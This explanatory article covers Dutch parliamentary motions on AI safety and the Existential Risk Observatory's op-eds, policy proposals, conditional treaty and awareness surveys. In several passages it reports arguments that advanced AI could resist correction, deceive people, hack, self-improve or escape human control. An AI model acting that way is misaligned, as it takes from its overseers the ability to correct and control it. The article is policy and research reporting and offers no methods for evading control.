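# Existential-risk advocacy and AI safety motions in the Netherlands

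## How the Dutch parliament steers AI policy

Since 2021 a few campaigners and politicians in the Netherlands have tried to persuade the government that advanced artificial intelligence could threaten humanity's survival. They include the Existential Risk Observatory, a small organisation in Amsterdam that took up the issue that year. From 2023 the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the directly elected chamber of 150 members, adopted motions on AI safety research and on losing control of advanced systems. Such motions do not bind the government, and much of the law on AI comes from the European Union, so a motion's effect depends on procedures that few people outside The Hague know.

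### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not qualify if civilisation later recovered. Researchers who count AI among these risks expect developers to build systems more capable than people, and point out that nobody yet knows how to give such a system goals that reliably match human ones. They argue that a system with the wrong goal could resist correction. Researchers who disagree think such systems are far off, that being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate, or that the discussion draws attention away from harm AI already does.

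Dutch politicians mostly use the English terms. AI safety means research and policy to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. AI alignment means making those systems act according to human intentions and values.

### From debate to vote

A motion (*motie*) is a short text in which the House asks the government to do something. *Handleiding Controlerende taak van de Tweede Kamer* (2020), a guide for schools by the Dutch civic education centre ProDemos, sets out the standard form. The House, having heard the debate, notes certain facts, considers why they are a problem, requests the government to take a concrete action, and proceeds to the order of the day. The government is asked to carry out only the request, so a member can mention human extinction in the considerations and still request no more than a letter.

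Much of the detailed discussion of AI takes place in committee debates, where the members for Digital Affairs question ministers, but the rules of procedure of the Tweede Kamer (2023) do not allow motions there. A member who wants to table one announces this after the minister's first round of answers and so obtains a short plenary sitting, called the two-minute debate. Each party gets two minutes for both its argument and its motions, and normally only parties that joined the committee debate may speak.

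The minister then advises the House on every motion. The Tweede Kamer's *Beoordelingskader voor moties* (2024), a letter to members from then-Speaker Martin Bosma, sets out the five forms of advice ministers have been able to give since 19 November 2024.

| Advice | When the minister gives it |
|---|---|
| *Oordeel Kamer* (left to the House) | The minister has no objection and thinks the motion adds something to existing policy |
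| *Ontraden* (advised against) | The minister objects to the content, for example on legal, financial, practical or political grounds |
| *Overbodig* (superfluous) | The motion backs existing policy, repeats an earlier promise or states the obvious |
| *Ontijdig* (premature) | The minister asked the member to hold the motion over, and the member refused |
| *Onaanvaardbaar* (unacceptable) | The minister objects so fundamentally that adoption could cost the minister's post or the cabinet's |

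The verdicts "superfluous" and "premature" were new. Until then ministers also answered "ontraden" (advised against) when they did not oppose a motion's content, so an "ontraden" from 2023 is weaker evidence of disagreement than one from 2025. The change also makes it easier to tell whether an AI motion affected policy, because a minister who now leaves a motion to the House concedes that it goes beyond what the cabinet was already doing.

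In spring 2023, according to a transcript, the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, three members each brought a motion to a two-minute debate on AI. Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV wanted an AI coordination centre. Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD wanted an inventory of AI's harmful effects on Dutch society, and talks with organisations about reducing the risks before the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, came into force. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 asked for a single government vision on new AI products such as generative AI. The minister of economic affairs, Micky Adriaansens, advised against the coordination centre: she shared the aim but thought the existing bodies could do the work. She left the inventory and the vision to the House. Van Weerdenburg protested that nobody was chasing the ministries, and Adriaansens kept to her advice. (The VVD and D66 were in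 government, the PVV in opposition.)

A member can rewrite or postpone a motion before the vote. *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Ergin* replaced a motion that the House had already printed and carries a new number, so one motion can appear twice in the files. To postpone a motion, a member asks the Speaker, as Marieke Wijen-Nass did for a motion on the police in the Tweede Kamer's *Ongecorrigeerd stenogram*. A minister who fully agrees with a motion can take it over, and the House then votes on it only if a member objects. In one Tweede Kamer debate, health minister Fleur Agema took over two motions in a row and called the next one premature because the House had not yet discussed her letter on the subject.

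Members normally vote by show of hands, party by party. In the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Wijziging van het Reglement van Orde* (2025), the Speaker names the parties in favour and records the rest as against, without naming individual members. Readers can calculate the margin by adding up each side's seats; 76 seats are a majority of the full House.

### After the vote

An adopted motion expresses the opinion of the House. It changes no law or budget, and a minister may decline to carry it out and explain why. Motions still carry weight because ministers need the confidence of the House, and a majority that feels ignored can eventually force them to resign. The House is unlikely to bring down a cabinet over a research programme on AI alignment, so the pressure usually consists of questions, letters and embarrassment.

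According to Bosma's letter, when the House adopts a motion against a minister's substantive advice, the cabinet must also report of its own accord, as soon as possible, how it will carry out the motion. Civil servants cited this duty in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Nota Kamerbrief aangenomen ontraden motie* (2025) when they asked their state secretary to approve such a report. For any other adopted motion, the member who tabled it has to ask for a reaction through the committee, so a motion the minister supported can be forgotten more easily than one she opposed.

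Ministers do not always fully carry out the motions that parliament adopts. In a debate on damage claims in Groningen, Sandra Beckerman of the Socialist Party told the Tweede Kamer that ministers had failed to carry out many adopted motions, or had done so only in part, and she proposed another motion to address this.

Members of the Tweede Kamer have complained about motions for years. Henri Bontenbal of the CDA proposed a cap on their number and reminded the House that its members had called motions a blunt instrument long before his party did. Only the CDA voted for the cap on 4 February 2025, although the Speaker agreed in the House that members table far too many motions. Because members table motions so readily, the adoption of one on AI shows that a majority was willing to support the text, but it is weak evidence of how much that majority cared.

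### Before ministers go to Brussels

National ministers negotiate and adopt EU laws in the Council of the EU, mostly together with the European Parliament. Heads of state and government set the EU's general direction in a separate body with a similar name, the European Council.

The House can first influence an EU law soon after the European Commission proposes it. The government sends members an assessment, the *BNC-fiche*, with its view of the legal basis, whether the EU should act, and where other member states stand. According to a document of the Tweede Kamer, members receive it within six weeks, or within three if they already plan a formal objection or a scrutiny reserve. A scrutiny reserve marks a proposal as important enough for special agreements on information, and the minister does not commit the country until he or she has discussed it with the House.

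After that, each ministry sends a quarterly overview of its EU negotiations, and before every meeting of either body the House receives an annotated agenda with the government's intended position. Members discuss that position beforehand, under the information agreements collected by the Tweede Kamer. If a committee debate leaves them dissatisfied, they can request a two-minute debate and table a motion telling the minister what to argue for. The prime minister faces a plenary debate before a European Council. Ministers report back after their meetings. In an older debate, one speaker listed these arrangements and said an outsider might think the House had nothing left to wish for. A later Tweede Kamer paper concludes that Dutch members receive a relatively large amount of information on EU negotiations compared with members of other national parliaments.

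An EU regulation applies directly in every member state and does not return to the House for approval once adopted, as the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst nieuwe EU-voorstellen 2020, commissie Financiën d.d. 28 januari 2021* (2021) states. Because the AI Act is a regulation, members have to influence the Dutch position while negotiations are still open. Even then, a minister who carries out a motion in full represents only one of 27 member states, so a motion can change the Dutch position without changing the European text.

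Members who want to make more than one request can write an initiative note (*initiatiefnota*), a policy paper with points for the House to decide on. Unlike a bill, it cannot become law. A committee debates the note with the government in a *notaoverleg*. Members can table motions during this meeting, which they cannot do in an ordinary committee debate.

### Cabinets and parties, 2022–2026

- 10 January 2022: Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet takes office, with the VVD, D66, the CDA and the smaller ChristenUnie. It resigns on 7 July 2023 over asylum policy and stays on as caretaker.
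- 22 November 2023: general election. The PVV becomes the largest party, with 37 seats.
- 2 July 2024: Dick Schoof, who belongs to no party, forms a cabinet of the PVV, the VVD, NSC and the farmers' party BBB. It falls on 3 June 2025 when the PVV leaves; NSC walks out of the caretaker cabinet in August.
- 29 October 2025: general election. D66 and the PVV win 26 seats each.
- 23 February 2026: Rob Jetten of D66 forms a minority cabinet with the CDA and the VVD.

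Caretaker cabinets ran the country for about twenty of the fifty months between the start of Rutte's cabinet and the start of Jetten's. A caretaker cabinet handles current business and tends to leave new commitments to its successor, so its ministers can justify doing little with a motion. Jetten's coalition has 66 seats, too few to vote down a motion by itself.

The parties that recur are these:

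- D66: social liberals, strongly pro-European.
- VVD: centre-right liberals and the party of Rutte, in all three cabinets.
- PVV: the radical-right, anti-immigration party of Geert Wilders.
- NSC: a centrist party that Pieter Omtzigt founded in 2023 around good governance. It won 20 seats that year and none in 2025.
- GroenLinks-PvdA: the alliance of the greens and Labour, which later took a new name as a merged party.
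- CDA: Christian democrats.
- Volt: a small party with sister parties across Europe, in favour of closer European integration.

### The WRR report of 2021

The text Dutch politicians turn to when they argue about AI predates all of these cabinets. On 11 June 2018 the government asked the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises government and parliament on long-term questions, for advice on AI and public values. The WRR responded in November 2021 with a report of some 500 pages, *Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie*, published in English as *Mission AI. The New System Technology* (2023). In it, Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021) called AI a "system technology", like the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. They meant a technology that turns up everywhere, keeps improving and makes other innovations possible. Because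 nobody can list in advance which public values such a technology will affect, they advised the government to build lasting capacity to deal with it, including a coordination centre. They grouped ten recommendations under five tasks: demystification, contextualisation, engagement, regulation and international positioning.

The chapter covers extreme risks under demystification, where Prins and colleagues listed two relevant "myths": that AI will soon equal human beings, and that malevolent AI may turn against them. They disputed the first by arguing that public contests are misleading. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but nearly 95 per cent of the answers there are titles of Wikipedia pages, so the victory showed skill at searching an encyclopedia rather than command of human language. They concluded that human-level AI was far out of reach with the methods of the day and would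 need fundamental breakthroughs. This conclusion, reached a year before ChatGPT, is the part of the chapter that has aged worst.

Prins and colleagues did not consider concern about superhuman AI absurd. They sided with the computer scientist Stuart Russell against Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, who had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that nobody is yet colonising Mars, whereas companies are investing heavily in human-level AI. He argued that it makes little sense to build a train that is heading for a cliff and trust that the fuel will run out first.

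On malevolent AI, the chapter draws on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who holds that being clever is different from wanting something, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who links the urge to dominate to testosterone. It adds that such scenarios distract from present dangers. On value alignment, it comes close to the view of existential-risk researchers that a system can be dangerous without ill will if it pursues a badly chosen goal with great skill. It retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible wipes out humanity so that nothing gets in its way, and describes single-minded AI as a greater danger than AI with wicked plans. Its much milder real-world example is Russell's account of social media algorithms that push users towards extreme content because extreme users are easier to predict.

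Little of this made it into the recommendations. The covering letter to Rutte summarises the main ones, including registers of government algorithms, training and certification, a legislative agenda and "AI diplomacy", and mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. It does call for more knowledge of AI's security risks, but as part of international positioning, the task under which the report deals with national security. Politicians can therefore cite the report's heading about myths to dismiss extinction risk, or the pages under it to support alignment research.

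The outgoing cabinet announced in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2021) that it would leave the substantive reply to the next cabinet. That reply came on 7 October 2022, and the Digital Affairs committee debated it on 25 January 2023 with four members present. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), Van Weerdenburg dismissed the reply as eighteen pages of window dressing with six signatures, and threatened to table the motions that led to her clash with Adriaansens two months later. Rajkowski, also speaking for the Party for the Animals on this point, asked the minister to press in Europe for "value alignment", so that advanced AI would keep acting on values that people hold.

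## The Existential Risk Observatory's op-eds, events and policy proposals

Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021. By the time Rajkowski brought up value alignment in January 2023, Barten had been trying since May 2021 to get Dutch journalists and politicians to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Since its founding, the Observatory has mostly written op-eds, organised public evenings and drafted policy proposals.

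### Founding, funding and reasoning

Otto Barten studied physics and sustainable energy, worked on wind turbines, and started a company that charged electric cars when sun and wind were plentiful. In an interview with Fleming (2024), *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late?*, he traced his concern to a lecture in London around 2019 by Anders Sandberg, a futurist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg thought it not unlikely that humanity would die out through its own technology. By December 2019 Barten was using LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, to look for people from outside AI to work on the problem.

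He gave a second reason in a podcast interview, Metacast's *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025). His charging company would have needed about ten years to reach any scale, and he thought that by then human-level AI might have made the work trivial or killed everyone. He also cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from AI. Barten finds these estimates realistic, though they are Ord's judgement and nobody can check them against past cases.

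The first board consisted of Barten, the entrepreneur Joep Sauren as treasurer, and Marko van der Wal, who worked at a publishing house, as secretary. The founders paid for everything themselves at first. In 2022 they received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. The Long-Term Future Fund and the think tank ICFG later contributed, but the sums were modest, and in November 2024 the organisation had enough money for about five more months.

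When the Existential Risk Observatory introduced itself to effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, it argued that researchers had neglected the general public. It expected greater public awareness of existential risk to bring more talent, funding and institutes, give the subject higher priority and widen the range of people working on it. This list did not include laws or treaties, which had become the organisation's main goal by 2024. Barten attributed their absence to low public awareness as well. He told Fleming that only 15 per cent of Americans in the organisation's surveys were aware that AI might cause extinction, and that a treaty would be hard to get accepted while so few were.

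### Op-eds from De Telegraaf to TIME

The founders preferred newspapers to social media because an op-ed has room for a careful argument and gains some credibility from the newspaper. They aimed for Dutch news outlets to be publishing 25 per cent more articles on existential risk by the end of March 2022.

The Existential Risk Observatory reached its target quickly because the baseline was low. It counted seven articles on existential risk and AI that national print media had published in 2021 without its help. Two op-eds of its own, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in the Amsterdam paper *Het Parool*, were enough for it to claim an increase of 29 per cent. This shows that editors were willing to print such pieces, but not that other people had started writing them.

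Its estimate of the effect is less reliable. The two newspapers claimed a combined 1.2 million readers, and the organisation cited research in which 15 to 20 per cent of an op-ed's readers change their opinion, about half of them lastingly. Applied to the full readership, those figures give roughly 90,000 to 120,000 people with a lasting change of opinion. But far fewer people read any one op-ed than read the newspaper, and the research did not cover these op-eds.

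The organisation encouraged others to copy its method, which was simple. Barten found academics willing to cooperate, hired a freelance press officer with experience in journalism, and wrote the op-eds with their help. He then approached journalists who knew the subject, and submitted again if an editor said no. In 2022 the organisation placed two more op-eds in a large Dutch newspaper, one co-written with someone from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The op-eds warned mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and called on the Dutch government to take inexpensive measures such as extra research on AI safety.

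Barten (2023) wrote about AI safety for the OECD's AI policy site in January 2023. TIME magazine's author page, *Otto Barten*, lists four op-eds, two from 2023 and two from 2024. He wrote the first, published on 27 February 2023, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They argued that even if developers could align AI with human values, it would remain an open question whose values those should be.

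The second op-ed, of 20 July 2023, called for a pause. Barten wrote it with Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, a movement that demonstrates for one. They argued that an AI that keeps improving AI would create a feedback loop and end in an "intelligence explosion". They could by then cite the hundreds of scientists and executives who had signed a statement on extinction risk, the UN Secretary-General, who had echoed it, and the British prime minister, who was putting £100 million into safety research. In the third op-ed, of 16 May 2024, Barten argued that AI is easier to stop than many people think. The fourth, of 15 November 2024, proposed a treaty.

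Barten counted about twenty other media items in the two years before that last piece. Meanwhile, Dutch newspapers had started covering the subject without him. Bio Based Press' *The 'danger' of AI* (2025) lists articles in *NRC* on four dates between June and August 2023, and in *Het Parool* on two dates in May and September. It also says that ten years earlier people did not see computers as a threat to mankind. This coverage followed the launch of ChatGPT and coincided with the statement on extinction risk, either of which would have attracted journalists anyway. The op-eds may have helped, but the number of articles doesn't show how much.

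### Evenings in Amsterdam and The Hague

The Existential Risk Observatory held its first event, a conference, in October 2021. The speakers included academics from Harvard, the University of Groningen and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the head of a climate organisation and a nuclear weapons activist. The organisation also hosted smaller gatherings, where opinion leaders, effective altruists and journalists could meet over drinks. It concluded from these that people mostly learn about existential risk in a social setting, and that it should therefore inform prominent people in the public debate, who would then inform others. One columnist had already written about AI risk, and another journalist offered to use his contacts to arrange a debate. In April 2023 Barten published a blueprint for organising a debate between experts and members of parliament.

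Later that year the organisation held its second evening on the subject at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debating centre in Amsterdam. Connor Leahy opened by video link. He runs Conjecture, a London company that does technical research on AI safety, and became known for partially reverse-engineering GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, from his bedroom. He was to explain why he considers AI an existential risk and what his company is doing about it. A panel then took up the international and Dutch politics, with three guests:

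- Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, the D66 member on the Digital Affairs committee, who had recently tabled a motion asking for more AI safety research.
- Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, who had worked on the AI Act.
- Joep Meindertsma, who had run an IT company before he became a full-time activist.

The programme brought together a sitting politician and people who wanted stricter policy. It included no one known for rejecting the extinction argument, and the organisers took the risk as given in their announcement. That suits an organisation that aims to inform opinion leaders, but it gave Dekker-Abdulaziz little chance to hear the strongest objections.

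The organisation also timed events around the international AI safety summits. It hosted talks with Stuart Russell before the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, before the second, in Seoul in May 2024.

After the Bletchley Park summit, the Existential Risk Observatory invited academics and policymakers for drinks at Dudok, a café in The Hague. Thirty-two people came. Barten explained the summit's outcome and discussed what role the Netherlands could play. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute spoke about the AI Act, which negotiators in Brussels had not yet agreed on. Dutch officials could still influence the text, so the meeting had a much better chance of affecting it than a magazine article for American readers.

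### Fifteen proposals in November 2023

In the same month, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Policy Proposals* (2023) set out fifteen measures for governments. The first was a pause on training any model with more computation than GPT-4, then the most capable system on the market. The organisation put the limit at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs during training. It argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe even during training, and that nobody knows how to rule this out for a model more capable than the existing ones. The limit would have to come down over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. The United States and Britain would go first. The organisation admitted that it was unclear how to keep a pause in place for more than a few years.

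Four further measures would cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, that fall outside the pause:

- Licensing: nobody may train such a model without a government licence, which a developer obtains by meeting safety requirements.
- Evaluations: testers check several times during training, and again afterwards, whether the model can deceive people, hack, or help someone make a bioweapon. Public institutes should eventually take over these tests from companies.
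- Auditing: outside auditors examine how the company governs itself, the model before its release, and the applications that others build on it.
- Hardware tracking: governments record where the specialised chips are, and verify that nobody is using a large concentration of them to train an unlicensed model.

The remaining proposals vary widely in ambition. The organisation wanted governments to publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction, set up an international AI agency, and make companies that train models fully liable for damage. It also proposed referendums on whether anyone should build superintelligence, a guarantee that every increase in capabilities can be reversed, and a ban on research that would advance frontier AI, with expert committees deciding which research falls under the ban. The research ban would affect universities heavily, and the organisation gives it one paragraph.

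Of the Existential Risk Observatory's proposals, public funding for AI safety research is the closest to Dutch politics. The organisation said governments should not spend this money on computing hardware. It wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all begun with at least some focus on safety, but that many people now thought they were mainly speeding AI up. It therefore wanted to leave technical alignment research to the companies and use public funding for other questions, such as how exactly AI could cause extinction and how to make a pause last. It called the lack of academic consensus on how AI could cause extinction "deeply problematic".

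### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

A year later Barten had dropped the demand for an immediate pause. In TIME he wrote that many people find a global pause politically unacceptable, since AGI may still be a long way off and AI can do much good in the meantime. But he argued that a single breakthrough could bring AGI within months, so the rules have to be ready beforehand. He proposed a treaty based on "if-then commitments", which take effect only when a system shows a dangerous capability. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had recommended such commitments in an article in *Science*.

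1. A group of countries signs, including at least the United States and China.
2. Their AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, judge how close the best systems are to loss of control, the point at which people can no longer stop an AI from achieving its goals.
3. When the institutes find that AI has come too close, every signatory halts potentially unsafe training within its borders.
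4. Work on narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery, continues. So does work on a more general system if its developer can show a regulator that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002 per cent a year.
5. The signatories verify each other's compliance and try to make sure that nobody builds uncontrollable AI elsewhere.

Barten assured readers that all existing AI was far below the danger level and would be unaffected. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 proposals, under which any model larger than GPT-4 was too risky. The treaty requires less now in return for a firmer commitment later, so its success depends on recognising when to stop.

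The example of 0.002 per cent, which Barten presented as the risk society accepts from nuclear reactors, shows how far off that is. A month earlier he had given Fleming 0.0001 per cent for the same purpose, and a paper he co-wrote the next year cites an American goal for reactor core damage that works out at 0.01 per cent. The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest. More importantly, engineers understand the parts of a reactor core well enough to estimate how often it will fail, but nobody has a comparable method for an AI system that might escape control.

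On LessWrong, one reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* asked whether countries were to "race to the brink" and hope that they could still stop there. Another asked how countries would verify compliance. Otto Barten also posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader objected that the headline promised a solution even though safety institutes would have to work out the crucial details later. Barten changed the headline and conceded that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause. He addressed the worry about the brink in the interview with Fleming, saying that countries should stop well before the point where control is lost because nobody will know exactly where that point is. He named long-term planning, manipulation, hacking and self-improvement among the capabilities that could define the limit, but did not specify the level or combination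 at which training should stop.

The longer version, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), appeared in March 2025. It reviewed the existing treaty proposals and found that most start from a limit on training computation, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. It did not choose a number, leaving the safety institutes to set and revise the threshold. A developer training a model above the threshold would have to let public evaluators look inside the model at regular intervals during training, and accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and safety culture. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. In this version, misuse and other malfunctions, as well as loss of control, can trigger a pause.

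For verification, Scholefield and colleagues suggested that governments could track chip shipments through customs and financial records, find data centres by satellite and by their electricity use, require cloud companies to know their customers, and inspect sites. Chips that report their own location would help, but need more research. These methods are more convincing than the plan for evaluating the models themselves. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to design valid and comprehensive evaluations, and they quoted Britain's AI safety institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also noted that China has no official national institute, although the op-ed in TIME had listed China among the countries that did. The Netherlands was not on their list of countries with an institute either, so for the time being it would have had to rely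 on the European Union's.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

The organisation kept promoting the treaty in 2025, including in the *South China Morning Post*. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, published in May, argues that each country may refuse to regulate AI for fear of giving the other an advantage, and that a treaty would bind both. It also cites Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who considers AI a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons.

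The hosts of the podcast on Metacast pressed Barten on whether any of this was realistic. They said that nuclear weapons have spread despite treaties, and that governments might not act on AI before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Barten replied that imperfect treaties are still much better than none, and he considered nuclear non-proliferation a relative success. He granted that US-China relations were bad for cooperation, but he saw a hopeful sign in the EU's code for AI companies, which in his view already obliges them to do part of what the treaty would require.

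The organisation also worked with PauseAI to build TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how AI models score on tests of dangerous capabilities. Barten acknowledged that a score of 100 per cent would not mean a takeover was imminent, because nobody knows what level of capability makes one possible.

*Solving the Right Problem*, a research project by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute that was under way in 2026, addresses that problem. The researchers are collecting every published account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, step by step, and asking experts which ones they have missed. They plan further papers to identify gaps and disagreements and work towards a consensus. The 2023 proposals called for governments to fund research on this question, and the safety institutes would need an answer before they could say that a system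 had come too close.

### Dutch critics and Barten's replies

Dutch criticism of the extinction argument is older than the Existential Risk Observatory. In December 2014 the philosopher Jos de Mul discussed the warnings of Stephen Hawking and others on the television programme *Buitenhof*. According to *Dutch National TV* (2014), a blog post by REINS, a Utrecht University research project that shared his view, De Mul held that people do not need a doomsday scenario to worry about their growing dependence on AI, and that handing responsibilities to machines is already dangerous when the machines are much less intelligent than people. He disputed the need for the extinction argument but did not show it to be false.

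Barten answered this kind of objection by telling Fleming that other harms are temporary by definition. If AI made 90 per cent of the population poor, he argued, they could vote for redistribution, but nobody can repair an extinction. He added that, judging by history, democracies may not get it right. His reply works for people who already think extinction is reasonably likely, but those who think the chance negligible will still want to deal with the harm they can see.

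Gerben Bakker, also a philosopher, called doom-mongering dangerously fashionable in *Het monster van AI blijkt vooral de weerspiegeling van menselijk gebrek*, an essay for the opinion pages of the weekly *EW*. He wrote that people fear most what they do not know, and that those who frighten them needlessly create a monster that grows with every misunderstanding. He expected resistance to AI to increase, and thought that enough was at stake without any Terminators. Before the Existential Risk Observatory published its first op-ed, it had considered whether it might cause panic or passivity. It had looked at social media reactions to earlier articles about existential risk and seen neither to any significant extent. This is weak evidence, because people who turn away from a subject in despair are unlikely to comment on it.

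Others doubt that AI will become powerful enough. In TIME, Barten quoted Yann LeCun, who compared the debate to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. Barten answered that one invention can suddenly speed up a technology, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, did in 2017. He conceded to the podcast hosts that it was reasonable to look at the chatbots of 2025 and wonder how they could take over the world. He expected both experts and the public to become more cautious as systems improved. By then the Dutch press was covering the dispute regularly. On 27 December 2024, *NRC* published van Est, Icke and colleagues' *AI* (2024) under a headline about whether AI was a tasteless mash or an existential danger.

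The most political criticism appeared in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* on 30 November 2023, the same month as the Observatory's fifteen proposals. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, Van Heezik (2023) described a strong existential-risk lobby that was influencing British and American policy, and reported critics' view that its focus on a future superintelligence mainly benefits Big Tech. This criticism only partly fits the Observatory. Its proposals included a cap on training, full liability for damage and a ban on training with copyrighted material, all of which would cost the large AI companies a lot of money. But licences tend to protect the firms that can afford them, and the Observatory wanted to leave technical alignment research to the same companies whose motives it distrusted.

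## What surveys found about Dutch awareness of AI extinction risk

The Existential Risk Observatory's strategy only works if an article or a video can make people connect AI with human extinction. In December 2022 the organisation began testing this on survey participants in the Netherlands and the United States. It has since repeated the US survey several times, but has published much less about its Dutch results.

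### The 2023 study

Alexia Georgiadis wrote the study for the Existential Risk Observatory. According to the organisation's *Paper Summary*, published in March 2023, the study covered 500 adults in ten surveys of 50 people, each based on one article or video. The participants came from Prolific, an online platform that finds survey participants who meet a researcher's criteria. The summary does not include the number of Dutch participants. A later post lists a total of 300 participants for the American surveys, which would leave 200 Dutch participants, but the post is imprecise about at least one other survey, so the split is uncertain.

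The materials included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning, a video of Elon Musk, articles from Salon and Vox, and two articles from the Dutch national newspaper *Trouw*. One *Trouw* article urged readers to think about AI because it would determine their future. The other argued that the dangers called for a more ambitious digital agenda in The Hague.

Participants answered the same questions before and after reading or watching. The study had two main measures:

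- Human Extinction Events: participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, the most probable first. Their awareness had increased if they named AI only afterwards, or ranked it higher than before.
- Human Extinction Percentage: participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. Any rise counted as an effect.

The organisation bases its public awareness figures on people's answers to the first question, given before they were shown anything. It counts people as aware if they wrote "AI", "robots" or "computers", but not if they wrote "technology". This means a person must name AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of extinction, which is a much stricter test than having heard of the risk.

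Awareness rose in 40 per cent of participants on average, with a range of 26 to 64 per cent depending on the item. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did. Women and people with a bachelor's degree changed their estimates more than others. The study found no increase in support for military involvement in AI development.

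Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that later ran a similar survey in Britain, reports that about 7 per cent of the Americans and 11 per cent of the Dutch named AI before the intervention. With 500 participants in total, this four-point difference could be due to chance, however they were divided between the countries. Georgiadis also examined whether country of residence affected how strongly people responded, but the summary reports no difference between the two countries.

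These effects are hard to interpret because the study had no control group. Participants listed causes of extinction again after reading or watching something about AI and extinction, so anyone who had paid attention knew AI was a possible answer. Some may have given it without believing it. The scoring also counted upward changes as successes and downward changes as no effect, so any random variation in people's answers would have inflated the result. A second group that read an article on another subject would have shown how much of the 40 per cent came from such variation.

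### From one op-ed to a number of people

The organisation used such results to estimate how many people its articles had persuaded. If 11 of 100 Dutch readers named AI beforehand, the average effect of 40 per cent would mean that 40 readers either named AI for the first time or moved it up their lists. The total naming AI afterwards would be 51 if all 40 were new, or 40 if they included the original 11 and only 29 were new. The organisation again assumes, without having followed up with its participants, that half of the effect lasts, so it would count about 20 lasting changes per 100 readers.

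The first two Dutch op-eds had a claimed readership averaging 600,000. A lasting effect on 20 per cent of those readers would mean 120,000 people per op-ed, at least twice the earlier estimate. But survey participants were given the article to read. According to Existential Risk Observatory figures, less than half of the two newspapers' readers read them in print. The rest read online, where it is easy to miss the opinion pages. If one reader in ten reads the op-ed, the estimate drops to 12,000.

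The organisation has since put its total at around 1.8 million people, with an average lasting rate of 22 per cent. That implies about eight million readers and viewers. Barten has acknowledged that the audience figures, which are mostly based on circulation, may be somewhat high.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports a second round of surveys, from April 2023, which tested seven media items on 350 Americans. An article from *The Economist* raised awareness in 52 per cent of its readers, the highest share, while two items from Fox News had the lowest, at around 30 per cent. The organisation suggested that people respond more to media they trust. That is plausible, but with 50 people per item even a gap between 30 and 48 per cent could be chance. A TIME op-ed by Yampolskiy and Barten, the organisation's director, raised the estimated chance of extinction by about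 4 points, one of the two smallest effects. An article in the same magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, raised it by 11.

### Awareness from 2022 to 2026

The American series now has five measurements, the latest of which is in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, from August 2026. The only newer figure for the Netherlands is second-hand. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list of opinion polls, credits the Observatory with a figure of 19 per cent for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It gives no date or sample size, but mentions the figure together with the American 15 per cent.

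| When | Where | Share naming AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | United States | 7% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| December 2022 | Netherlands | 11% | Observatory, via Rethink Priorities |
| April 2023 | United States | 12% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| April 2024 | United States | 15% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Undated | Netherlands and United Kingdom | 19% | Observatory, via PauseAI |
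| July–August 2024 | Great Britain | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| December 2025 | United States | 24% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| August 2026 | United States | 34% | Existential Risk Observatory |

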